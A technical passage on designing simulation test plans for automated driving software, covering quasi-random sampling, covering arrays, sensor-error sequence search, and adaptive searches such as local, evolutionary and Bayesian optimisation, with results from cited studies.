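The constant is 4 for two parameters, 24 for three and 73,920 for six. The table shows how many tests are enough to reduce the dispersion to 1 per cent. The grid figures are exact for points at the centres of equal cells. The other figures follow from the proved upper limits, and those for random draws apply to the expected dispersion.

| Parameters | Grid | Halton–Hammersley | Random draws |
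|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 400 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 2,400 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 100 million | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 336,000 | 50,000 |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 7.4 million | 60,000 |

With five or more parameters, the proved limit is better for random draws than for the quasi-random set. These limits are worst cases, so they don't show that random draws are better in practice. With three continuous parameters and 100 Halton tests, Majumdar and colleagues report a dispersion of 0.043 for their cruise-control study, while the formula for the related set guarantees only 0.24. With six parameters, though, the theorem doesn't guarantee good coverage after a few thousand Halton runs. Better plans exist in principle. According to Hinrichs and colleagues, the smallest number of points for a given dispersion grows only with the logarithm of *d*, whereas random draws need a number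 proportional to *d*. The exact minimum is still unknown, but *Lower bounds on the minimal dispersion of point sets via cover-free families* (Trödler, Volec and Vybíral, 2025) raised the known lower limits.

Halton sequences also spread tests poorly when there are many parameters. The ninth and tenth parameters use the primes 23 and 29, so their first values are (1/23, 1/29), (2/23, 2/29), (3/23, 3/29) and so on, and the first 22 tests lie on a straight line. If these two parameters were fog and rain, the early tests would never combine dense fog with light rain. *A User's Guide to Sampling Strategies for Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that Sobol points form patterns too, and that both sequences fill the gaps less well in higher dimensions.

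Ferree tried three remedies: skipping the first points, leaping over a fixed number of points after each one used, and scrambling the digits. With ten parameters and a leap of 1,000, rain only took values between 63.65 and 72.71 on a scale from 0 to 100. This happened because a leap of 1,000 uses every 1,001st point, and 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13. Rain, the fifth parameter, used base 11. Adding a multiple of 11 never changes the last digit in base 11, so all the values stayed within one eleventh of the range. The fourth and sixth parameters, with bases 7 and 13, had the same fault. Ferree found it with a histogram of the generated values, a check that takes a minute and should come before any long series of runs. The final plan skipped the first 20 points, used no leap and scrambled the digits.

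### How many random tests find a rare failure

Random draws come with a different kind of assurance, which depends neither on the shape of the failure region nor on the number of parameters. Suppose the region fills a share *p* of the parameter space. One random test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

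*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Share of the space that fails | Random tests for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of tests needed is approximately 3 divided by *p*. This assumes that every test inside the region fails. If chance events in the simulator let the car avoid failure in half of those tests, a 1 per cent region behaves like one of 0.5 per cent and needs 598 tests. *p* is the region's share of the declared ranges and doesn't measure how often such situations occur on real roads.

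The 95 per cent applies to one particular region, while dispersion covers all boxes at once. Among 299 random tests, the widest gap between neighbouring values of a single parameter is expected to be about 2.1 per cent of its range, by the argument Hinrichs and colleagues use for large *n*. That gap, extended across the full ranges of the other parameters, forms an untested box about twice as large as the 1 per cent region. A tester looking for one suspected fault can rely on the 299 tests, but they don't show that every region covering 1 per cent of the space has been tested.

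### The Paracosm pedestrian study

Majumdar and colleagues compared random and Halton plans on the pedestrian scene. A small neural network, which they had trained on 403 samples from manual driving, steered and accelerated the car using camera images. They ran 100 tests for each of six strategies. Four strategies used their last 15 tests for local search, aimed at either fast collisions or near misses.

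| Strategy | Failures in 100 tests | Fastest collision (m/s) | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7 | 10.5 | 0.092 |
| Random + search for fast collisions | 13 | 11.1 | 0.109 |
| Random + search near misses | 13 | 10.5 | 0.126 |
| Halton | 10 | 11.3 | 0.041 |
| Halton + search for fast collisions | 20 | 11.9 | 0.043 |
| Halton + search near misses | 13 | 11.4 | 0.043 |

The dispersion figures match the theory's predictions. The random plan left an untested box as large as one spanning half of the distances and 1.5 m/s of speed. With Halton points, the equivalent box spans half of the distances and less than 0.7 m/s. The Halton dispersion is also close to 0.04, the 4/*n* limit for the van der Corput set with 100 tests.

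The difference between 7 and 10 failures can be explained by chance. If both plans had the same failure rate, two sets of 100 tests would differ by three or more failures a little over half the time. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 7 per cent from one of 10 per cent would take about 1,350 tests per plan. Halton points also shouldn't be expected to find more failures. Both plans spread their tests over the whole rectangle, so the share of tests that fail approximates the share of the rectangle where the car crashes. Spreading the tests more evenly makes this estimate vary less, but doesn't raise it on average.

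The 20 failures of Halton with local search are harder to attribute to chance. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as that between 7 and 20 in only about 1 per cent of cases, and one as wide as that between 10 and 20 in about 6 per cent. But the local search, which looked for fast collisions, started from runs that had already crashed and tried small variations of them. Since Halton points are the same every time, the first 85 tests probably repeated those of the plain Halton plan, which found 10 failures in all. If so, at least 10 of the 15 extra runs ended in a collision. These collisions show that parameter values near a known crash are dangerous, but not that the search found 10 new faults.

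This study dates from 2019, and its lasting result is the measured difference in dispersion, which doesn't depend on the driving software at all.

### Later comparisons

Ferree ran a larger comparison, with 800 Halton and 800 random scenarios over the ten weather parameters. It tested Learning by Cheating, a driving model that steers by a single camera. The model's score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The Halton scenarios were clearly more evenly spread. The sun's average height should have been 0 degrees, and it was 0.06 with Halton points and −3.82 with random ones. The model drove much worse at night, so the random scenarios were slightly harder for it.

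In Ferree's main result, the running average of the score came within 5 per cent of its final value after 381 Halton scenarios, against 673 random ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores varied so much that the average after 400 random tests typically differs from the average after 800 by about half a point, which is also about 5 per cent of the final score. Which plan settles first therefore depends a good deal on luck, and Ferree ran each plan only once. Repeating one set of 50 scenarios four times with the same parameters gave averages of 9.25, 7.02, 7.91 and 7.20. Spreading the tests more evenly can't remove that noise, but it adds almost no time, since either list took about 3.6 seconds to generate and the 800 runs took 72 hours.

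*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of simulation methods for investment decisions, reports that quasi-random sampling is widely recommended. Direct comparisons of sampling methods are less common than such recommendations. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reviewed 42 studies of laboratories that run their own experiments and found that most studies compare their methods with random sampling, and few with grids or Latin hypercubes.

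A recent driving comparison, *Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System* (2025), also leaves out Halton, Sobol and Latin hypercube plans. In its scenarios, a car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle, and the parameters are the difference in speed, the distance and the duration of the manoeuvre. The full grid had 11,776 scenarios, of which each method could select 482. Each test counted as covering the area around it in the parameter space. This area was wide where a scenario was harmless or rare, and narrow where it was dangerous and common. The paper also measured how accurately the 482 results located the boundary between collisions and safe runs.

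| Method | Grid covered | Error in locating the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.3% | 19% |
| Combinatorial | 86.5% | 14% |
| Importance sampling | 72.0% | 7% |
| The paper's own method | 100% | 8% |

The paper's own method reaches 100 per cent because it keeps adding tests until its measure of coverage is complete, so the second column is more informative. Importance sampling, which concentrates tests where danger seems likely, covered the least but located the boundary best. Most of its tests had the other car cutting in at a short distance, where the collisions occurred.

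## How can combinations of conditions be covered?

Dispersion measures the empty space between tested values, so it doesn't work for discrete parameters such as a car's color. For these, testers count combinations, checking, for example, whether any test had both fog and a white car ahead. Running every possible combination usually takes far too long. A covering array is a much shorter list of tests that still contains every combination of values of any *t* parameters, where *t* is a small number such as 2 or 3.

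### Failures that need several conditions at once

Some faults cause a failure only when several conditions hold at the same time. In an example from Kuhn (2012), a device failed if its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. The program checked the altitude, then the volume, and ran the faulty line only if both conditions held. A tester who tried every altitude with a normal volume, and every volume at a normal altitude, would never have run that line.

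Suppose the pedestrian scene has three yes/no conditions: rain, night and dark clothing. They have eight combinations, but the following four tests contain every pair of values:

| Test | Rain | Night | Dark clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In any two columns, the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 each appear once. If the car hits every pedestrian who wears dark clothes at night, test 2 finds the failure even if nobody suspected that pair. If the failure also needs rain, the car passes all four tests, because 111 is not among them. The tests also miss a failure that needs rain, daylight and light clothing (100).

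The number *t* is the strength of the array. Strength 3 would require all eight tests here, so it would save none. Arrays save tests when there are many more parameters than *t*.

### How many random tests contain every combination?

Random tests also contain many combinations, and a short calculation gives a sufficient number of tests. Suppose there are *N* yes/no parameters, each set by a fair coin flip.

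A particular combination of *t* values appears in one test with probability 1/2^*t*. All *n* tests miss it with probability (1 − 1/2^*t*)^*n*, which is at most e^(−*n*/2^*t*). There are C(*N*, *t*) ways to choose *t* parameters, and each choice has 2^*t* combinations of values. The probability that at least one combination is missing cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities. This rule is called the union bound, and it holds even though the combinations overlap. To keep the risk of a gap below *d*, it is therefore enough that

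C(*N*, *t*) × 2^*t* × e^(−*n*/2^*t*) ≤ *d*.

Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ 2^*t* × (ln C(*N*, *t*) + *t* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*)).

For 20 parameters, strength 3 and a 1 per cent risk, there are 1,140 groups of three parameters and 9,120 combinations. The formula gives 8 × (7.04 + 2.08 + 4.61), so 110 tests are enough. Testing every combination of all 20 parameters would take 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tests.

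| Strength *t* | Random tests for 20 yes/no parameters, 1% risk of a gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 110 |
| 4 | 254 |
| 5 | 568 |
| 6 | 1,238 |

Each extra condition in a combination slightly more than doubles the number of tests, while extra parameters add few. At strength 3, which covers every combination of values for any three parameters, going from 20 parameters to 100 raises the number of tests from 110 to 150.

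The 110 tests also contain most of the larger combinations. A given combination of five values has a 97 per cent chance of appearing in them.

### Building an array and leaving out the impossible

A constructed array can be much shorter than a random list. If every parameter has *v* values, any *t* of them have *v*^*t* combinations, and each test contains only one of these, so an array needs at least *v*^*t* tests. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a program with 20 inputs of 10 values each, which has 10²⁰ possible combinations of settings. Covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests, and one tool did it with 180. The random formula, with 10 in place of 2, gives 1,446. For combinations of four, the paper estimates about 20,000 tests.

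Finding the shortest array is hard, so many methods add one test at a time, choosing the one that covers the most new combinations. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) chooses each test with integer programming, a standard technique for finding the best whole-number solution under constraints. Its example has three categories: weather (sunny, rainy or cloudy), road (straight or T-junction) and the ego vehicle's action (drive straight, turn left or make a U-turn).

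One way to write this as an integer program is to give each value a variable that is 1 if the next test uses it and 0 otherwise. The variables within a category must add up to 1, so that a test has exactly one kind of weather, for example. Each uncovered pair gets its own variable, which can be 1 only if the variables for both of its values are 1. The solver then finds the test with the largest sum of pair variables. If the first test is a sunny day on a straight road with the car driving straight on, a rainy U-turn at a T-junction adds three new pairs, the most any test can add.

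A car can't turn left where there is no junction. In the integer program, this becomes the constraint that the variables for "straight road" and "turn left" add up to at most 1. It reduces the number of pairs from 21 to 20 and the number of complete combinations from 18 to 15. Nine tests are enough to cover all 20 pairs. In the following table, each cell is one test and gives its road:

| | Drive straight | Turn left | U-turn |
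|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | straight road | T-junction | T-junction |
| Rainy | T-junction | T-junction | straight road |
| Cloudy | straight road | T-junction | T-junction |

If testers build the array first and delete the impossible tests afterwards, they may also lose the only tests of some possible pairs. For example, if the only test of a straight road in cloudy weather included a left turn, deleting it would leave that pair untested. Constraints can also exclude situations that are illegal but possible. If testers exclude pedestrians on motorways because the law forbids them, they won't test what the car does when one appears.

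### Where the 90 per cent claim comes from

Testing pairs or triples of conditions makes sense only if few failures require larger combinations. Tuncali and colleagues (2018) write that combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90 per cent of software failures. They cite a 2013 textbook by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, but the evidence goes back to studies of bug reports from around 2000.

Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data, and compared them with earlier studies. In one of these, which examined 15 years of medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97 per cent of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than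 six. In *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, Kacker and Kuhn likewise know of no reported failure involving more than six variables.

The pattern is fairly consistent, but the data have gaps. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. Bug reports include only failures that somebody noticed and could explain, which is harder when a failure needs many conditions. The proportions also vary between parts of the same program. In the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, testing pairs of inputs revealed over 80 per cent of the bugs that stopped it from finding correct plans, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces.

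The researchers themselves were cautious. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a summary by the US standards institute NIST, calls the data "certainly not conclusive", and one of its six studies used errors that researchers had planted. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) point out that nobody can know in advance how many conditions must combine to trigger the faults in a system. More recently, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing combinations of four to six factors, but says this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

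In their conclusion, Kuhn and colleagues expect the approach to work less well for real-time software whose failures depend on sequences of events. This is the most important limitation for driving software, because closed-loop driving depends on such sequences and an ordinary covering array does not specify their order.

### Does it carry over to neural networks?

All these studies examined conventional software, where a few explicit checks often determine whether a fault is triggered, as in Kuhn's device. A neural network computes its output from all the pixels of an image, so there is no obvious reason why its failures should depend on only a few conditions.

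Conditions can interact to cause failures. In 2019, Tuncali and colleagues kept a car and a pedestrian in the same positions and changed only the car's type and colour and the colour of the pedestrian's trousers. When the car and trousers were both blue, the network detected the car and the pedestrian. When both were white, it missed the car. When they kept both white but changed the type of car, it detected the car and missed the pedestrian. Whether the network detected a white car therefore also depended on the type of car. But four images are too few to establish how many conditions such failures usually need, and because both colours changed together, they don't show which colour mattered.

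An invented example shows how a network could break the pattern. Suppose its confidence that it sees a pedestrian starts at 0.90, each of ten adverse conditions (rain, glare, dark clothing and so on) lowers it by 0.06, and the car ignores anything below 0.45. It then takes eight conditions for the car to ignore the pedestrian, and no array of strength 7 or less guarantees a test with eight of them. But any eight are enough, so the failure occurs in 56 of the 1,024 combinations, and 54 random tests have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The effects are unlikely to add up so neatly in a real network, but the example is a good reason to run random tests alongside an array, as Tuncali and colleagues also recommend.

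### An array first, then a search

A covering array needs a finite list of values for each parameter, but speeds and distances are continuous. Sim-ATAV, the test framework of Tuncali and colleagues, therefore first runs a covering array in which each continuous parameter has only a few levels. It then keeps the discrete values of the most promising tests and varies the continuous parameters freely.

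Their 2018 experiment used the one-way street where a pedestrian crosses and turns back. Twelve parameters had five values each: the colours and models of five cars, and the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers. Fog was on or off, and the three continuous parameters had four levels each. That makes 31.25 billion combinations but only 2,562 pairs of values, and 47 tests covered every pair. By the same reasoning as above, 47 random tests would miss about 310 pairs.

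Tuncali and colleagues compared three strategies, each with 20 trials of 200 runs. They looked for glancing failures, with a robustness as close to zero as possible. The first strategy drew all parameters at random. The other two began with the 47 array tests and spent the remaining 153 runs on the combinations with robustness closest to zero, with at most 50 runs for each. One drew the continuous values at random, and the other used simulated annealing, which changes the current values and keeps changes that improve the score, but sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. On average, the array with annealing came closest to zero, followed by the array with random values, then the purely random strategy.

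Better coverage of pairs explains little of this difference, since 200 random runs would be expected to miss only about 0.5 of the 2,562 pairs. The two array strategies differed from random testing mainly in spending three quarters of their runs near combinations that had already come close to the boundary. The experiment did not include annealing without an array, so it can't show how much the array itself contributed.

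The 2019 version simulated a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, about 1.4 seconds ahead of the ego vehicle. Strength can differ between parameters, so Tuncali and colleagues covered all triples of the four they considered most important: the ego vehicle's speed, its position in the lane, the pedestrian's speed, and the model of the parked car beside the pedestrian. They covered only pairs for the colours, which brought the total to 195 tests. Annealing could then use up to 300 further runs for each requirement, starting from tests that had narrowly passed.

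| Requirement | Failures in the 195 array tests | Further failures from the search |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 67 | 5 |
| Camera detects visible objects in time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision shortly after a perception error | 67 | 12 |

The array found most of the failures, but the two columns don't show which method is better, because the scene was hard by design and the search started from cases the car had just passed. Every violation of the third requirement includes a collision, so it also violates the first. The array found 67 violations of each, so they must be the same 67 tests. This means that the camera system had missed or misplaced a visible object shortly before every collision in the array. That doesn't prove that perception errors caused all the collisions, but it is a reason for engineers to check perception first.

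### Combinations of roads and manoeuvres

Li and colleagues combine conditions at a higher level. A ComOpT test starts as an "abstract scenario", such as a left turn at a T-junction in cloudy weather. The program searches a digital map for a matching place by comparing the angles between roads. A junction with angles of about 180, 90 and 90 degrees is a T, and one with three angles of about 120 degrees is a Y. The program then fills in the remaining values, mostly at random. For "cloudy", it can use any fog setting from 0 to 0.3.

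When a run reveals no problem, ComOpT can add another vehicle designed to cause one. It picks a point on the path the ego vehicle took, such as where it crossed into another lane. If the ego vehicle got there after 6 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s in that lane has to start about 60 m before the point. ComOpT adjusts this distance from run to run so that the new vehicle arrives just ahead of the ego vehicle. Any added vehicles must also fit the abstract scenario. If "mild traffic" means three to six vehicles and the scene has four, ComOpT can add at most two.

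Li and colleagues used ComOpT to test version 6.0 of Baidu Apollo, the driving system that Kim and colleagues later tested with SafePlanner. They stopped after 15 abstract scenarios and ran each with three sets of values.

| | Original scenarios | With added vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 45 | 273 |
| Any problem | 39 (87%) | 243 (89%) |
| Collision or near miss | 5 (11%) | 130 (48%) |

Most of the problems in the original scenarios were uncomfortable or illegal driving, such as repeatedly braking and accelerating for no reason, or running a red light despite having enough room to stop. Apollo also failed to make simple right turns because it didn't change lanes first. Covering combinations of roads and manoeuvres was enough to reveal these faults. Collisions and near misses mostly required an extra vehicle at a particular place and time. Apollo may not have been at fault in all of them,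 since ComOpT had placed the vehicles to provoke a collision. Some problems were also artefacts of differences between the simulator's map and Apollo's own.

The coverage is limited by the categories and the map. The simulated part of San Francisco had no roundabouts and no roads where Apollo could overtake in the oncoming lane, so head-on collisions couldn't happen unless someone broke the law. Testers can still count which combinations they have covered, which is harder with newer methods. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift since 2023 towards AI models that generate whole scenarios, and lists weak coverage of specific operational design domains as a persistent gap.

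### Expert values or whole ranges

When a continuous range is divided into levels, an expert traditionally picks one value to represent each level. But a speed of 60 km/h may be harmless on a straight road and dangerous in a sharp bend, so one value can't represent "medium speed" everywhere. In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues propose semi-concrete scenarios as an intermediate step between logical and concrete ones. A semi-concrete scenario fixes the discrete values, such as the type of car, but leaves the continuous ones as ranges. A program then draws a new value from each range for every test.

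Birkemeyer and colleagues tested an adaptive cruise control. A tree-shaped model with 193 features described the possible scenarios and specified which features were compulsory, optional or mutually exclusive, so that the program never generated an impossible combination. An algorithm called YASA then selected scenarios that covered either every feature or every pair of features. To measure how good the tests were, the researchers generated 50 faulty versions of the cruise control and counted how many each set of tests exposed. They repeated the random draws ten times.

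The comparison had three methods. The first used one expert value for each of a continuous parameter's three sub-ranges. The second drew values from anywhere in the full range. The third drew values from within each sub-range, so it still covered combinations of low, medium and high values. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

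| Coverage | Choice of continuous values | Tests | Faults found, compared with expert values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | Expert values | 7 | |
| Single features | Full range | 5 | more (*p* = 0.042) |
| Single features | Sub-ranges | 7 | more, but uncertain (*p* ≈ 0.07) |
| Pairs | Expert values | 80 | |
| Pairs | Full range | 30 | no difference (*p* = 1.0) |
| Pairs | Sub-ranges | 80 | more (*p* < 0.005) |

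The clearest result is in the last row, where random values within the sub-ranges exposed more faults than the experts' values with the same number of tests and the same coverage. Expert values have the same weakness as a grid, because they repeat in test after test. Drawing from the full range did no better than expert values when the tests covered pairs, but it needed only 30 tests instead of 80, a considerable saving when simulation takes a lot of computing time.

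Birkemeyer and colleagues also tried discarding useless scenarios. If nothing came within range of the car's sensor in the first 10 seconds, the program drew new values, up to 50 times. With single-feature coverage, this helped the full-range method (*p* = 0.03) but had no clear effect in the other three cases. Discarding scenarios added 1.2 per cent to the simulation effort for full ranges and 14 per cent for sub-ranges.

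The study makes ten such comparisons, so a *p* of 0.03 or 0.042 could easily be due to chance. The advantage of sub-ranges with pair coverage would remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The study covers only one cruise control and 50 artificial faults, so it is unknown whether this advantage extends to other systems or faults.

### Errors that change during a run

All the arrays so far keep the conditions constant throughout a run, but sensor errors can come and go, and their order can decide whether the car crashes. If the position sensor can be accurate, off to the left or off to the right in each second, a 20-second manoeuvre has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences.

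Many of these sequences share long stretches, which Minnerup and Knoll avoid simulating twice in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems against Sensor and Actuator Error Combinations*. Their program saves the complete state of the simulator and the driving software after every second, then continues from each saved state with every possible error. If two sequences put the car within the same 10 cm square and at nearly the same angle, the program merges them by continuing only one. A stable controller keeps pulling the car back towards its planned path, so most sequences soon merge. The number of states then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the manoeuvre instead of exponentially.

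In one test, a car reversed between two walls 3.2 m apart while its position estimate was off by up to 10 cm, an error that could change instantly. The program simulated 4,414 one-second pieces in just under three minutes. It would have needed more than 50,000 simulated seconds without saved states, and more than a trillion without merging. It found a collision in which the position estimate was first off to the left, so the car steered right. The error then jumped to the right, and the car steered left to correct it, reaching an angle large enough to hit the wall. Minnerup and Knoll note that a constant error in either direction would not have revealed this collision.

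Merging can also hide failures, because two states with the same position and angle may differ in speed or in the controller's stored data, and the program would drop one of them. In this test the errors didn't affect the speed, but Minnerup and Knoll expect that other scenarios will require comparing more variables. The method also requires software that can save and reload its entire state.

Minnerup (2017), in *An Efficient Method for Testing Autonomous Driving Software against Nondeterministic Influences*, developed the idea further. The later program, STARVEC, always continues from the state that differs most from those it has already explored. Minnerup compared it with simpler methods in ten parking and lane-following scenarios, measuring the average simulated time until the first collision. Four of them show the range of results:

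| Scenario | STARVEC (s) | Random errors (s) | Constant errors (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel parking | 9,088 | 769,203 | 1,867 |
| Narrow curve | 2,059 | 8,067 | 249,333 |
| Narrow lane | 5,988 | 65,516 | over 1 million |
| Cross parking | 5,245 | over 1 million | over 1 million |

STARVEC found a collision in all ten scenarios. Random errors and constant errors each caused a collision in four of them within a million simulated seconds, and errors that alternated at regular intervals did so in only one. Constant errors were faster than STARVEC in parallel parking. It makes sense to try constant errors first, since testing them takes little computation.

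The comparison favours STARVEC because Minnerup used STARVEC to set the difficulty. For each scenario, he increased the car's safety margins until STARVEC needed more than about 5,000 simulated seconds to find a collision, and used smaller steps if it then found none at all. This ruled out scenarios in which only another method would have succeeded. A separate test, in a corridor of repeated narrow barriers, better shows when STARVEC helps. Random errors took less time than STARVEC to get through the first 20 metres, but their time then rose steeply, passing 100,000 simulated seconds before the 30-metre mark, while STARVEC's time grew almost in proportion to the distance.

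The same approach works for other drivers. In one scenario, the ego vehicle was trying to merge in front of a truck that could brake or accelerate at any time. The truck slowed and the car began to merge, but then the truck sped up and the car braked. The truck slowed again and the car moved forward, then stopped when the truck accelerated. The car then wrongly predicted that the truck couldn't get past and would have to stop, so the car pulled out and the two collided.

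## When does learning from earlier tests find failures faster?

An adaptive search needs fewer runs when similar scenes have similar scores, because a near miss then means a collision may be nearby in the parameter space. But each test has to wait for earlier results, so the work is harder to split across many machines, and some methods need minutes of computing time to choose a test.

Whether a search that learns from earlier tests counts as fast depends on how many tests random sampling would need. If a share *p* of the parameter space fails, random sampling takes 1/*p* tests on average to find the first failure. That is 20 tests when 5 per cent of the space fails, and 1,000 when 0.1 per cent does.

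### Local search

Local search changes the values of one test slightly and keeps the change if the score improves. The earlier car that holds 15 m/s and never brakes makes a simple example. A convenient score is the time gap between the car's arrival and the period the pedestrian spends in its path. The search tries to bring this gap down to zero:

| Run | Speed (m/s) | Trigger distance (m) | Gap (s) | Decision |
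|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 30 | 0.50 | start here |
| 2 | 2.0 | 33 | 0.30 | keep |
| 3 | 2.1 | 31 | 0.31 | reject, go back to run 2 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 33 | 0.07 | keep |
| 5 | 2.2 | 36 | collision | |

Random draws would need 20 runs on average to find a failure, but the search had a lucky start. Steps this small would take far longer if the search started at 9 m/s and 55 m, where the gap is 2.9 seconds.

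In this example the gap shrinks steadily towards the collisions from every direction, but real software is often less regular. Suppose the smallest distance to the pedestrian dips to 0.8 m at a trigger distance of 45 m, is larger on either side, and reaches zero only between 57 and 58 m. A search that starts at 40 m stops at 45 m, because 44 m and 46 m both give a wider miss. That point is a local optimum, which is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. To escape, the search can restart from a random point or sometimes accept a worse result, as simulated annealing does.

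Another problem is a flat score, which gives the search no direction. A pass-or-fail score is flat until the search finds a failure, and even a distance can be flat. If the camera detects the pedestrian perfectly up to a fog density of 0.7 and misses her beyond it, the car may stop 3 m short of her at every density below 0.7, so the distances give no sign that denser fog causes a failure.

*Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) combines local search with random draws. Its random neighbourhood search draws tests at random until one scores above a threshold. It then draws more tests near that one, changing rain and cloud by at most 5 points out of 100 and the sun's angle by at most 10 degrees. Once at least six earlier tests lie close to the high-scoring one, the search goes back to random draws. Because the search is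 random until the first high score, it can be faster than plain random testing only at finding later ones.

Ramakrishna and colleagues included the method as one of the samplers in ANTI-CARLA and compared it with random sampling. They tested Learning by Cheating, the camera-based model that Ferree also used, on tracks in two simulated towns and varied the cloud, rain, time of day and traffic. A test failed if the car collided, broke a traffic rule or didn't finish its route.

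| Town | Sampler | Failures in 100 tests | Total time (min) | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Random | 17 | 325 | 3.1 |
| 3 | Neighbourhood search | 27 | 384 | 4.2 |
| 5 | Random | 13 | 140 | 5.6 |
| 5 | Neighbourhood search | 21 | 176 | 7.2 |

The improvement per hour is about 30 per cent in both towns. Chance could explain either difference alone (*p* ≈ 0.09 and 0.13). The combined result is more convincing (*p* ≈ 0.02), but this calculation treats the tests as independent, and tests from the same small box are not. The local searches in the Paracosm pedestrian study also added collisions close to known ones.

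The failures ANTI-CARLA found formed clusters, mostly in heavy rain at dusk. An engineer can guess the cause of clustered failures more easily than if they were scattered over the whole parameter space.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search works with a group of tests, called a population. The program runs all of them and selects those with the best scores as parents. Crossover then builds a new test by taking some parameter values from one parent and the rest from another. Mutation changes a few values at random, for instance by moving the walking speed from 2.4 to 2.6 m/s. The new tests form the next generation, and the cycle repeats. All tests in a generation can run in parallel, which is an advantage over a search that changes one test at a time.

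Crossover works well when parameters act separately. If one parent has thick fog that delays detection and another has a badly timed pedestrian, a child with both may cause a crash even though neither parent did. Crossover works badly when it separates values that cause a crash only in combination. The car that never brakes hits the pedestrian if her speed times the trigger distance is between 75 and 105. A pedestrian at 2 m/s with a distance of 45 m and one at 3 m/s with 30 m both give 90, so both parents result in collisions. Swapping their distances gives 2 × 30 = 60 and 3 × 45 = 135, so the car misses the pedestrian in both children.

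Mutation keeps the population from becoming uniform. Crossover alone can only rearrange values that the first generation contained, so mutation is needed to introduce new ones. Too much mutation turns the search back into random testing.

An evolutionary search can also pursue several objectives at once, such as a small distance to the pedestrian and hard braking. Suppose the car passes the pedestrian at 0.5 m with braking of 2 m/s² in test A, at 2 m with braking of 8 m/s² in test B, and at 2.5 m with braking of 6 m/s² in test C. The program drops C because B has both a smaller distance and harder braking. It keeps A and B because A has the smaller distance and B the harder braking. This avoids having to decide how to weigh distance against braking, but it requires a larger population, since with many objectives few tests beat any other on all of them. Ramakrishna and colleagues avoided that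 complexity by adding an estimated risk to a penalty for actual traffic violations, with equal weights, and left a version with separate objectives for future work.

### Bayesian optimisation

A local search looks only at its current test. Bayesian optimisation uses all earlier results to predict the score everywhere in the parameter space, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The model that makes the predictions is a surrogate, because it stands in for the expensive simulator. The procedure has five steps:

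1. Run a few seed tests, for example from a Latin hypercube.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results.
3. Use a selection rule, called an acquisition function, to pick the most promising untested values.
4. Run the simulator with those values.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It assumes that two tests have similar scores if their parameter values are close, and a kernel expresses how quickly the similarity fades. Awasthi and colleagues use the common squared exponential kernel. For one parameter, with its scale set to 1, it is

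*k* = exp(−½ × (difference ÷ length scale)²).

Given a list **y** of past scores, the prediction at a new point is a normal distribution with

mean = **k**ᵀ*K*⁻¹**y** and variance = 1 − **k**ᵀ*K*⁻¹**k**.

Here **k** lists the similarity of the new point to each past test, and the matrix *K* lists the similarities between past tests. Multiplying by *K*⁻¹ prevents two nearly identical tests from counting as separate evidence.

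With a single past test, the mean is just *k* × *y* and the variance is 1 − *k*². Suppose a test at a trigger distance of 40 m scored 1, where higher is more dangerous and 0 is the assumed average, and the length scale is 5 m. The model then predicts the following:

| Trigger distance | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 1 | Chance of beating 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 m | 0.98 | 0.20 | 46% | 0.4% |
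| 42 m | 0.92 | 0.38 | 42% | 6.7% |
| 50 m | 0.14 | 0.99 | 19% | 8.4% |
| 60 m | 0.00 | 1.00 | 16% | 6.7% |

The last two columns illustrate an acquisition function called probability of improvement. It picks the point with the best chance of beating the highest score so far by at least a margin ξ:

probability = Φ((mean − best score − ξ) ÷ standard deviation),

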